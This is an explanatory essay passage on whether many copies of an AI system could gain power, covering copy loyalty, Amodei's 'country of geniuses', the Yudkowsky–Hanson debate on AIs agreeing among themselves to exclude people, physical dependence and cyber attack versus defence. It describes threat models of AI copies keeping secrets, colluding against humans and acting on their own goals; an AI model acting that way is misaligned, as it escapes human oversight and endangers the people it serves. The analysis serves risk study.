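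Copies of one AI might all make the same choice. A hundred thousand copies might keep a secret as reliably as one if the model were willing to help, but they might all refuse if it were not. Their loyalty could therefore matter more to power than any gain in output per copy. However, nobody knows how reliably copies would stay loyal after doing different work for a long time, and investigators could find evidence in their records even if none of them spoke up.

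Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, uses a similar image for powerful AI, a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". His essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) describes millions of copies of a system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields and works 10 to 100 times faster than a person. The copies can work on separate tasks or collaborate as people would. Unlike Patel in his picture of an automated firm, Amodei does not assume that the copies coordinate perfectly.

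He also doesn't expect unlimited progress. He argues that slow experiments, missing data, the complexity of some systems and human institutions would all hold the copies back. He guesses that they could achieve 50 to 100 years' worth of biological progress in 5 to 10 years, a speed-up of about ten times. That would be a weak escape from the limits of human-scale reasoning, and the speed-up is small compared with the number of copies.

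Amodei returned to the image in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026) to discuss danger. He asks readers to imagine advising a government on the threat from a country of 50 million people, all more capable than any Nobel Prize winner, that appears in about 2027. His worries include the country acting on its own goals and someone else using it to seize power. Neither worry depends on the country's members becoming more productive as their number grows, but the image does assume that they can act together when they need to, which the citizens of real countries often fail to do.

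### Rivals with similar AI

An AI system would have less power over others if several rivals had systems of about the same ability. How much less depends on how quickly a small lead grows. Yudkowsky imagines a project seven days ahead of its nearest competitor. The project is only about 18% more capable if capability doubles every month, but 128 times as capable if it doubles every day, which might be enough to stop the competitor from catching up. Hanson objects that information leaks and trade would spread improvements before any project gained such a lead.

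Yudkowsky argued in 2008 that people could fall behind all AI systems even if the systems stayed level with one another, because AIs with no concern for people would find it easy and profitable to agree to leave them out. Hanson disagreed that this would be easy. He argued that AIs would depend on property rights and other institutions to keep the peace among themselves, and would not want to endanger those institutions by attacking people.

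History gives reason to doubt Hanson's answer. European settlers in many places enforced contracts and property rights among themselves while taking land from Indigenous peoples, so an institution can protect its members and exclude others. People would start in a stronger position than Indigenous peoples did, because people already run the courts, power stations and chip factories. That advantage would shrink as AI systems took over running them.

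It is also unclear whether rival AIs would restrain one another. *Cooperation with and between AGI's* (2022) responds to *Gaming the Future*, a Foresight Institute book predicting that many different AIs would provide checks and balances like those in the US constitution. Yudkowsky expects capable AIs to make agreements that leave each of them at least as well off as conflict would. Ideally, they would read each other's code and merge their goals, much as Dai proposed. This would require a kind of organising ability that no present system has shown, and current models' failures in simple cooperation games suggest that it will not come automatically.

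### Dependence on the physical world

An AI system needs chips, electricity and, for now, people to maintain its hardware. Kelly uses "thinkism" to mean the belief that only a lack of intelligence holds back progress. Physicists a thousand times smarter would still need a particle collider to learn what happens to certain particles, and biologists would still have to wait for cells to grow.

Yudkowsky accepts that equipment is the main limit in some fields, but thinks most are different. Astronomers schedule every minute on their telescopes, which suggests that equipment limits their work. Most laboratories close at night so that the researchers can sleep. If equipment were the main limit there, the owners would hire enough people to run it around the clock. Closing at night is a reasonable sign that researchers' time is scarce, though a laboratory may also close because an experiment has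 to run undisturbed until morning.

He also expects a capable system to look for faster ways to act on the world. In his 2013 scenario, an AI works out how proteins fold, orders custom proteins from laboratories that deliver within three days, and uses them to build molecular machines. He thought such machines would probably follow very soon after people solved protein structure prediction. In 2020, the AI system AlphaFold largely solved it for single proteins, and no such machines have followed. This counts against his claim that they would follow soon, but it does not refute the whole scenario, in which a system far more capable than AlphaFold also designs the machines.

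Slow steps can control the pace of a process even when they make up a small part of it. In the first nuclear reactor, about 0.6% of the neutrons appeared after a delay, and the reaction doubled every two minutes. Yudkowsky notes that it would have doubled every tenth of a second if it had not depended on those delayed neutrons. He suggests that the time needed to build new sensors and tools might slow AI self-improvement in the same way.

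Physical dependence protects people best against a system whose goal is to survive and expand, because the system would have to keep its suppliers alive and cooperative until it could replace them. This dependence gives less protection against a system, or a person using one, whose only goal is to cause damage. The 100,000 copies looking for security flaws would need only the computers they already run on.

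### Defenders who organise too

Defenders could run the same search. Suppose their copies examine the million computer systems first and find 90% of the thousand flaws, leaving 100 undiscovered. An attacker whose model also finds 90% of flaws, but makes independent mistakes, would find about 90 of the remaining 100. An attacker using the defenders' model might find far fewer, because it would tend to miss the same flaws. Shared blind spots would therefore help the defenders here, although they weaken a team of copies in most other work.

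Defenders must also fix the flaws they find. A hospital may have to test a fix, wait for a quiet period and shut down equipment before installing it. If that takes three weeks, the ten hours the copies spent searching hardly affect the total. The attacker can use a flaw as soon as a copy finds it, without any help from the hospital's staff.

Defenders have advantages as well. They can inspect their own software before releasing it, disconnect important equipment and share fixes openly, while an attacker has to stay hidden. They could also let AI systems install urgent fixes without waiting for a person. That would remove much of the delay but give those systems access to the hospitals, power stations and banks the defenders are trying to protect.
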